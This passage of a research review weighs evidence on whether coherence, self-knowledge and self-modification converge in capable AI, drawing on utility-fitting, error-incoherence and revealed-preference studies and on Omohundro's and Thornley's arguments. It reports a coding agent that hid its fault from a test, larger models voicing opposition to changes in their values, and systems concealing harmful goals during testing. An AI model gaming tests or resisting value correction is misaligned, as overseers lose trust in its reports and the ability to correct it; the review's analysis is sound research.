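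A locked account limits what savers can do without changing how they decide, so it isn't self-modification in the strict sense. Quitting smoking comes closer, because nicotine dependence helps produce a smoker's later choices. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account that returned their deposits only if they passed a nicotine test after six months. Eleven percent accepted. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test, and the difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months. No money depended on the second test, so the smokers or their routines had probably changed.

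Habits and drugs act on the person more directly. Someone who goes running every morning may eventually do it without deciding to. Disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, makes people ill if they drink, so taking it in the morning changes how the body will respond to alcohol that evening. These methods are slow or crude compared with editing a program. A person can't look up which connections in the brain produce a craving, test a change on a copy, or restore the earlier version if the change goes wrong.

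Some people use such methods to become more consistent over time. A person might prefer $110 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, but prefer $100 today to $110 in a month. After a year, that person will want to reverse the original decision. In the Philippine experiment, women whose answers showed this kind of impatience were more likely to open the restricted account. The account let them protect their present plans from a change of mind they may have foreseen, much as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its present utility function. But the account enforces the earlier plan even if the later preference is wiser.

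Commitment devices of this kind don't remove circular preferences or the inconsistency in the Allais choices. The closest equivalent that might is the first stage of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, where participants could let a rule such as transitivity make a decision for them, and most did. When participants had to choose for themselves, however, they broke rules 30 percent of the time if they had accepted them and 24 percent of the time if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

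## Whether the properties draw together as systems become more capable

Someone who expects the three properties to converge can reply that nearly all these cases involve narrow or limited systems, and that the gaps will close as capability grows. Testing this requires measuring the same property in weaker and stronger systems, which researchers have done most often for coherence. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they use "coherence" to mean different things.

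### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and had them choose one by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order and treated the share of answers choosing an outcome as the strength of the preference for it.

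They then fitted a model from psychology, named after Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome varies a little each time the agent considers it. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the fit looks for the values that best match the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose A over B 84 percent of the time, B over C 84 percent and A over C 98 percent. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit by checking whether it predicted the more frequent choice in pairs they had left out of the fitting. The fit's accuracy rose steadily with model size.

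The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that decided every pair by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

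However, growing capability does not seem to bring every kind of consistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum up to five years later. The larger the model, the better its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the first months of delay reduce a payment's value the most. Such discounting causes the changes of mind that the Philippine savings account guarded against. Every choice in the experiment included an immediate payment, so the results don't directly show models changing their minds in this way.

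### How much the fit proves

Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference, they often picked the same letter regardless of the order of the options. Averaging the results from both orders turns this into a 50–50 choice, which they interpret as indifference. In support, they show that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. But if a habit of picking "A" overrode a weak preference, the average would also be 50–50. Averaging can also produce a ranking that the separate answers lack, as it did in the moral test.

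The forced choice itself may create some of the differences between countries. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's fitted utilities that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment with the same countries and two rating scales. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the scale had no neutral answer, but the scores were much more even when it had one.

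Chawla and colleagues object to describing a model by a single ranking plus random noise. If the noise is the same for every option, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent should pick A over C at least 70 percent of the time. The models they tested broke this rule far more than chance allows. Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the rule too. But it can't produce a cycle of majority choices, like the one GPT-OSS 20B showed with the athlete, the executive and the old woman. The formula can still predict most choices correctly if such cycles are rare.

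Chawla and colleagues' results also show no simple trend between two generations of Google's Gemma models. In the runaway car scenario, the number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices fell from about two for Gemma 3 12B to one for the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, it rose from one to about three.

### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Stating a preference for an object such as a kayak has no consequences for a language model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer cycles in their preferences. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the six models that most favoured options in one position. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation without the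 position-biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer to include those models, arguing that circular choices are incoherent whether they come from a position bias or from conflicting values. Including them is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's choices, but less useful for finding out whether capable models develop a stable set of goals, since the same trend would appear if more capable models had a weaker habit of picking the first option.

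Capability is also confounded with reasoning in this experiment. The six least capable models all answered without reasoning, while the six most capable could all reason first. Reasoning improved consistency in the experiments by Tak and colleagues, but it can't explain the trend in *Utility Engineering*, where the models answered immediately.

A consistent preference may still have little influence on what a model does. *Do LLMs have desires* raises this objection to paired-choice experiments, which give a model no chance to work harder for what it prefers. According to Wang and colleagues, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. Wang and colleagues' own experiment did find preferences that influenced what models did. When models could choose between a short and a long version of a tedious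 task, such as sorting words alphabetically, more capable models tended more strongly to choose the short one.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal should fail in much the same way every time. A model that is a "hot mess", with no consistent goal, should fail differently on each attempt. The researchers usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

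error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

In programming tasks, the code either passes a test (1) or fails it (0), and the error is the average squared distance from passing. The table applies the formula to three invented models, each given ten tests.

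| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always fails the same five tests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| B passes each test half the time | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| C passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A and B fail equally often, but A's failures are completely predictable. C fails a fifth as often as B but still has a higher error-incoherence, because the measure doesn't depend on how many errors a model makes.

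Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain the rise, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts still had higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

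Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts lowered it more. If model B averaged five attempts, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.05 while bias² stayed at 0.25, so its error-incoherence would fall from 50 to 17 percent. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

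Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose noisily. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

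They conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Whether this measures coherence

A blog post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's conclusion depends on an ambiguous word. By the paper's measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, while a superhuman system that almost never erred could be highly incoherent if its few errors were random. Model C is a small example of the same problem. The post adds that most of the experiments found error-incoherence unchanged or falling with size, and that a system hiding a harmful goal could look harmless and erratic throughout testing. One commenter points out that good play in some games is random, so an ideal player of rock, paper, scissors would vary its moves without being confused about what it wanted.

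A member of the paper's team replied, accepting some of this criticism. They proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, acknowledged that the team had not studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence inconsistent.

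Another commenter defends part of the original argument. A system that was very good at achieving goals in general but had acquired the wrong one would usually know the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures would be consistent. Unpredictable failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The post's author doubts that they are much evidence, because a system that concealed its goal would not fail consistently during a test.

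Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect disorder, since almost none of the ways a complex system could behave maximise one fixed quantity. The post's response is that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet language models write it because training pushes them to. AI companies are now training models to complete long tasks, which pushes the models towards sustained pursuit of a goal.

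The critics are right that error-incoherence does not test coherence as economists define it. It requires a correct answer from the tester, whereas GARP tests only whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other. Model A's perfectly regular failures could come from a missing skill rather than a goal. The measure is also compatible with the trend in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers before looking for a ranking, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measure. A large model could have a clear ranking of outcomes and still fail at a long task in a different way each time.

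### Ranking animals, machines and organisations

The hot mess idea began with a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, ran in 2023. Fourteen scientists with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning took part. Some of them listed 60 living creatures, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five participants then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. In every category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

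This evidence consists of impressions from very few people, who disagreed widely about coherence. The question they answered also combined how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function, whether it serves a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on the critical post notes that an entity can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A thermostat fits a simple goal better than Google does, but a company with many complicated goals need not be working against itself. Participants may also have rated intelligent creatures as less coherent because observers find their aims harder to work out.

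Even if the ranking is right, it offers little reassurance about powerful AI. People ranked as less coherent than many simpler animals, yet people have far more influence over those animals' lives than the animals have over people's.

### Self-knowledge and self-modification in stronger models

The evidence on reflectivity varies with the kind of self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* found that larger models describe their habits no more accurately than smaller ones, and contrasts this with Lindsey's concept-injection results, in which the strongest Claude models did best. However, Atkinson and colleagues found that the gap between Qwen models' choices and their reports closed with size and training.

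Systems' ability to modify themselves has grown, as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the STOP experiments shows. But researchers gave self-editing agents the opportunity by building the loops in which they edit themselves and permitting them to do it, so the agents' scores can't show whether the tendency that Omohundro describes is growing.

Mazeika and colleagues tested something closer to that tendency, which is how a model regards changes to its own values. They took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which it would reverse the ranking, and measured how much the model valued that future. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would also oppose such reversals.

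The result concerns what models say they prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show models resisting changes in practice. Cleaner data could also explain part of the trend, because small models' fitted utilities contain more noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. When Liang and colleagues let coding agents revise their written values, the agents did not keep the ones they started with.

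### Two properties in the same models

Trends from separate experiments can't establish that the properties appear together, because the experiments use different models and tasks. None of the studies described here measures all three properties in the same set of models, though some measure consistent choice and self-description together.

*AI Wellbeing* (2026) uses several measures of how good or bad an experience appears to be for a model, without assuming that the model is conscious. In one, the model reports on a single interaction. In another, it compares two past interactions and chooses the better one. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), these two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models and agreed more closely in more capable models.

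This is the most direct evidence that consistent preferences and accurate self-description grow together, but both measures rely on the model's own statements. A more capable model might give matching answers because it has a clearer idea of what people expect an AI assistant to like, and an outsider with the same idea might predict those answers equally well.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their priorities with their decisions. A model read a patient's details and diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In a separate question, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. The researchers used these answers to work out how heavily the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm.

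Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. It should diagnose the illness whenever the probability is above 20 percent, where the expected harm from either error is equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). If it does this but reports that the two errors are equally bad, its report is wrong, because the threshold would then be 50 percent.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, using both high and minimal reasoning for GPT-5. The models' decisions were substantially, though imperfectly, consistent with their probabilities and the inferred costs. But all of them did poorly at describing those costs and at adopting different ones that the researchers specified. Three models are too few to reveal a trend, but GPT-5 was still better at choosing consistently than at describing its own priorities.

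## Which steps of the argument the cases support and which they break

The table grades each system on the three properties, and these grades are judgements. "Narrow" means the property covers a small domain or one kind of change, and "partial" means it covers more but has large gaps.

| System | Coherence | Reflectivity | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go programs | Narrow: nearly consistent about positions | Absent: plan moves without a model of the player | Absent: fixed weights during play |
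| AIXI | Strong: by definition | Absent: never considers that a machine makes its choices | Absent: no action reaches its program |
| Self-AIXI | Strong: maximises expected reward | Partial: predicts its own actions | Absent: no action reaches its program |
| Ideal agent that ignores its changes to itself | Partial: consistent until it changes its goal | Absent: assumes its policy will stay the same | Strong: can replace its policy or goal |
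| Ideal agent that foresees those changes | Strong: keeps its first ranking | Partial: predicts what its successors will do | Strong: can replace its policy or goal |
| Compiler with a nightly script | Absent: no ranking of outcomes | Absent: no self-model | Narrow: one change, which its developers chose |
| STOKE and AlphaDev | Narrow: rank programs by a score | Absent: no self-model | Absent: edit other programs |
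| EURISKO | Absent: rules inflated their own scores | Narrow: learned from a bad edit | Strong: edited its rules and code |
| Self-editing coding agents | Partial: depends on the model inside | Narrow: read their code but not their weights | Partial: rewrite the scaffold only |
| Language models | Partial: good on investments, poor on moral wrongs | Narrow: some access to current states, little to habits | Absent: fixed weights in use |
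| People | Partial: often correct simple contradictions, keep others | Partial: judge their choices but often misexplain them | Narrow: slow change through habits or drugs |

The three properties separate most cleanly in narrow programs and in agents that exist only as mathematics. People and self-editing coding agents, two of the more general real systems, have some of each property and none in full. Someone who expects convergence would predict this, but it is weak evidence, because a system that can do many things will probably have a little of most abilities.

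Each property tends to appear where design, training or selection rewarded it. AlphaZero ranks moves consistently because its designers had it predict a single value. KataGo misjudges rings of stones, probably because opponents with the same blind spot rarely punished the mistake. GPT-4o predicted its own answers poorly until researchers trained it to predict them. But a property can also be a by-product of training for something else, as when the Qwen model learned to report preferences after training only on choices.

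### Whether capable systems try to improve themselves

Chess and Go programs don't take the first step in Omohundro's argument, in which a capable system sets out to improve itself, because their actions can't change their code. They might still affect their computer by accident. For example, a program's search might use so much memory that the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The search could then examine more positions, and training might reinforce this heavy memory use. The program would have gained resources without representing the computer or changing its code.

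Self-editing agents provide little evidence of a motive to self-improve, because researchers built and started the loop that changes them. Omohundro calls self-improvement a force of nature and points to the human self-improvement industry, then worth $8 billion a year. People are a reasonable test of this claim because they have goals and some means of changing their future behavior. But most people offered the restricted savings account in the Philippines or the deposit contract for smokers turned it down. Some may not have needed it or may have disliked the terms, but the motive is clearly weaker in practice than Omohundro's description implies.

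Salib (2024) disputes this step in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that the incentives are more complicated than the classic arguments assume. Omohundro's warning about careless changes suggests one complication. Suppose an upgrade would make a system 10 percent better at its goal but might replace that goal with a worthless one. The upgrade is worth the risk only if the chance of losing the goal is below about 9 percent, since 0.91 × 1.1 is roughly 1. A system that couldn't estimate that chance might reasonably decide not to upgrade. The motive to self-improve therefore depends partly on the self-understanding that Omohundro expects to come afterwards.

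### Changing without understanding

Omohundro expected a system to study itself in detail before changing anything. Self-editing coding agents mostly skip this step, and they can because the surrounding system keeps their earlier versions. Without backups, an agent whose edits failed half the time would have less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten edits.

EURISKO fits Omohundro's expectation better, since it needed labels on the parts of its code before it could edit them successfully.

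Trial and error also can't protect a goal that the test doesn't measure. One coding agent, for example, got a perfect score by hiding its fault from the test. Omohundro worried most about changes that subtly alter what a system is trying to do, and a benchmark score may not reveal them. The cases therefore break the claim that a system must understand itself to modify itself, but not the narrower claim that it needs either self-understanding or a very good test to keep its goals through many modifications.

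### Writing down a goal and guarding it

Omohundro argues that a system expecting to keep changing has reason to state its goals explicitly and protect them. Otherwise, a random error or an arsonist's suggestion might lead an agent that loves books to start burning them.

None of the working systems in the table is a clear example of a self-modifying system preserving its own values. Researchers wrote the coding agents' values, and the agents did not keep them when they were free to revise them. Lenat had to add EURISKO's protected layer. The best support is Everitt and colleagues' theorem that a realistic agent keeps acting on its original utility function, but the theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each change will do.

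Omohundro also describes three unusual cases in which even an ideal agent would change its utility function:

- The function might be about itself. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero can get what it wants by overwriting it.
- Storing the function might take up a lot of space, so the agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- The agent might add a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals, so that they believe its threats.

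The last case matters most because many agents have rivals. A coherent agent that understands itself well could decide that the best way to achieve its current goal is to adopt a different one.

### Removing one's own contradictions

People are the best test of whether self-inspection removes inconsistency. They often correct simple contradictions but stand by many others. In the experiments, the researchers found the contradictions for them.

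A machine that could read its own code might search for contradictions using far fewer resources than a person would. Omohundro expects it to remove every irrationality, provided that this doesn't use too many resources. But a repair can also be bad by the agent's present preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has to give up one of these preferences to become consistent. If it gives up the preference for C over A and comes to prefer A, its future self may pay to swap C for A, which its present preferences rank as a change for the worse. The same problem arises whichever preference it gives up, so it has a reason to refuse each repair even though it also has a reason to become consistent.

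### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

Omohundro argues that agents will end up maximising expected utility, because any other agent can be exploited. Yudkowsky defends a similar claim in the Arbital entry *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* and shows how someone who makes the Allais choices could lose money. In this version, the person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million.

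1. A switch determines which of the two long shots the person will get. It is set to the 10 percent chance of $1 million, and the person pays a penny to change it.
2. Someone rolls the first of two ten-sided dice. Nine times out of ten, the roll rules out any prize.
3. Otherwise, the switch now decides between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The person pays another penny to move it back.

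The person would have done better to leave the switch alone, whatever the result of the first roll. Someone who foresaw the second payment would refuse to make the first, as the far-sighted professor refused the dean's simplest scheme.

Yudkowsky's claim doesn't require an agent to know any decision theory, because programmers, training or the agent itself will remove whatever causes particular losses. Perfect coherence would take too much computation. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem and a lemma together, because the lemma helped it see a proof. Yudkowsky expects only that people won't be able to predict any large inconsistency, since the agent should easily remove any flaw that people can easily find.

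The entry also lists ways this could fail. Training might not remove one kind of flaw, or a flaw might do no harm. A system could also become powerful by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of hardware, while its makers prevent it from modifying itself or creating other agents. KataGo resembles this last kind of system, and its training failed to remove a flaw that a person can learn to exploit. Yudkowsky's exceptions therefore allow for KataGo, a superhuman player with a predictable inconsistency.

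Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its twitching maximises a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The creature is coherent by that standard, so coherence alone can't show that an advanced AI will pursue goals or gather resources.

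Grace replies that coherence also depends on what is going on inside an agent. Suppose an assistant agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has agreed to pay $6 for something worse than the $5 membership. The assistant, its makers and its users all have a reason to correct that, even though an observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices.

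Grace argues that such corrections make goal-directed behaviour more likely but don't guarantee it. Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans consistent about the Allais choices. Grace also notes that it may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk needless losses. The most often cited theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. It does not address exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, using sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns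 avoidable losses but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness means that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley finds that Omohundro's 2007 derivation of expected utility overlooked this axiom, and offers a counterexample. An agent prefers a Fabergé egg to the same egg with a one-dollar fee, but has no preference between a long-lost wedding album and either version of the egg.

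The agent's lack of preference differs from indifference because an extra dollar doesn't settle the choice. Someone indifferent between two jars that each hold ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever jar gains an eleventh. No utility function can describe the agent, because it would have to assign the same utility to A and B, and to B and A−. That would make A and A− equal, but the agent prefers A.

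A trader might try to exploit the gap by offering B in exchange for A, then A− in exchange for B. An agent that accepted both offers would have its egg back and be a dollar poorer. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A− and keeps B. This policy doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−.

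Thornley's proof that this always works assumes that the agent has no circular preferences, knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. The agent also has to remember what it turned down. Reflectivity helps it avoid losses, even though it never becomes fully coherent.

In a published exchange, a critic responds that every theorem has assumptions, and proves that an agent can't have circular preferences if it puts a price on every switch and nobody can pump money out of it. Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it excludes only cycles. Assuming that the agent can price every switch also means assuming that its preferences are complete. By the end they agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether earlier writers made a serious mistake.

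*Agency is not a natural kind* responds to the objection that a policy like Thornley's is just a utility function under another name by pointing out that almost any behaviour maximises something. The threat of losses would support Omohundro's conclusion only if it forced an agent to put all outcomes in a single ranking, and it doesn't. The essay's example, which draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, is someone who has no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. That person can avoid exploitation by switching careers only when the new one is strictly better. Taken literally, though, this rule could leave a bad writer stuck if the only way to become a good writer were to work as a lawyer first.

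Even circular preferences may cost an agent little. To exploit them, someone has to know what they are and be able to offer the right trades. That person might make more money by trading on information the agent lacks. Companies in competitive markets often let their boards decide by majority vote, although three directors with different rankings can produce a circular result. The effort spent removing every inconsistency could also have gone into understanding the market.

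The last step of Omohundro's argument therefore holds only as a tendency. Agents and their makers have reason to remove habits that make them repeatedly lose something they value, but the resulting agent could still have gaps in its preferences and could still be dangerous.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Omohundro assumes that the system that makes the improvements also benefits from them. Eric Drexler drops this assumption. AI research consists of many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, preparing data, running training and testing the results. Developers could automate each task with a separate tool that does its job and stops. Better tools would speed up the research that produces the next ones, so AI could improve faster and faster even if no tool modified itself or had a model of the whole process.

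AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini is a small example of this. Companies already divide an agent's work in a similar way. A firm has a legal duty to its shareholders, its board makes plans, and its employees carry them out.

If Drexler is right, rapid progress in AI is not in itself evidence that any one system has all three properties. His argument shows that AI can advance without such a system, but it doesn't show that developers will avoid building one. Anyone with access to a system that only answers questions can ask what it would do given a certain goal and certain tools, then write a program that carries out the answers. Researchers built the self-editing coding agents in much this way, by putting a language model inside a loop.

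### What competition and long tasks favour

Commercial pressure is one reason to expect developers to combine the properties. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* points out that an AI able to run a company or trade shares by itself could create a lot of wealth. Some developers will build such systems whatever the risk, so safer designs have to compete with them. The author replies that companies also depend on reputation, status and goodwill, and that market incentives are "only half the story".

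*Agency and Coherence* argues that selection favours coherence. In its example, simple replicators have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators have reflexes that form a cycle, turning X into Y, Y into Z and Z back into X. Those without cycles reach useful situations more often, so they leave more copies. Once they are common, they begin to exploit the rest, which increases the pressure towards coherence. Most AI models train alone and face only the weaker pressure that exists before this exploitation begins.

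A reader's comment on that argument shows that a little incoherence can pay. Suppose a coherent agent takes one unit of time per step, while a careless rival takes 0.99 but has a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each step. If a single mistake loses the race, the rival wins whenever it makes none:

| Steps in the task | Chance that the careless agent wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 68 | 50.5% |
| 69 | 49.98% |
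| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The careless agent does better than the coherent one until tasks get long. This supports the view that coherence will grow as companies train AI to work for longer, but the numbers depend on each mistake ruining the whole task. An agent that can notice a mistake and go back a few steps needs much less consistency to finish.

Selection of this kind favours coherence, and the replicators become coherent without representing or rewriting themselves. The case for all three properties depends more on what long, varied work requires. An agent that runs a project for months has to keep to one aim, judge which parts it can do well and carry lessons from one week to the next. Overconfident models lost money on contracts they should have declined, so better self-prediction would have reduced their losses. An agent that saves its own instructions can keep an improvement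 that would otherwise disappear when the session ends.

Developers could supply much of this from outside the agent. One program could check the agent's work against the original aim, another model could forecast where the agent will fail, and a person could approve lasting changes to its instructions. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a language model was no better than other models at predicting its tendencies from its records, so an outside forecaster need not be worse. But outside checks take time and money, and a company can save some of both by giving its agent more control.
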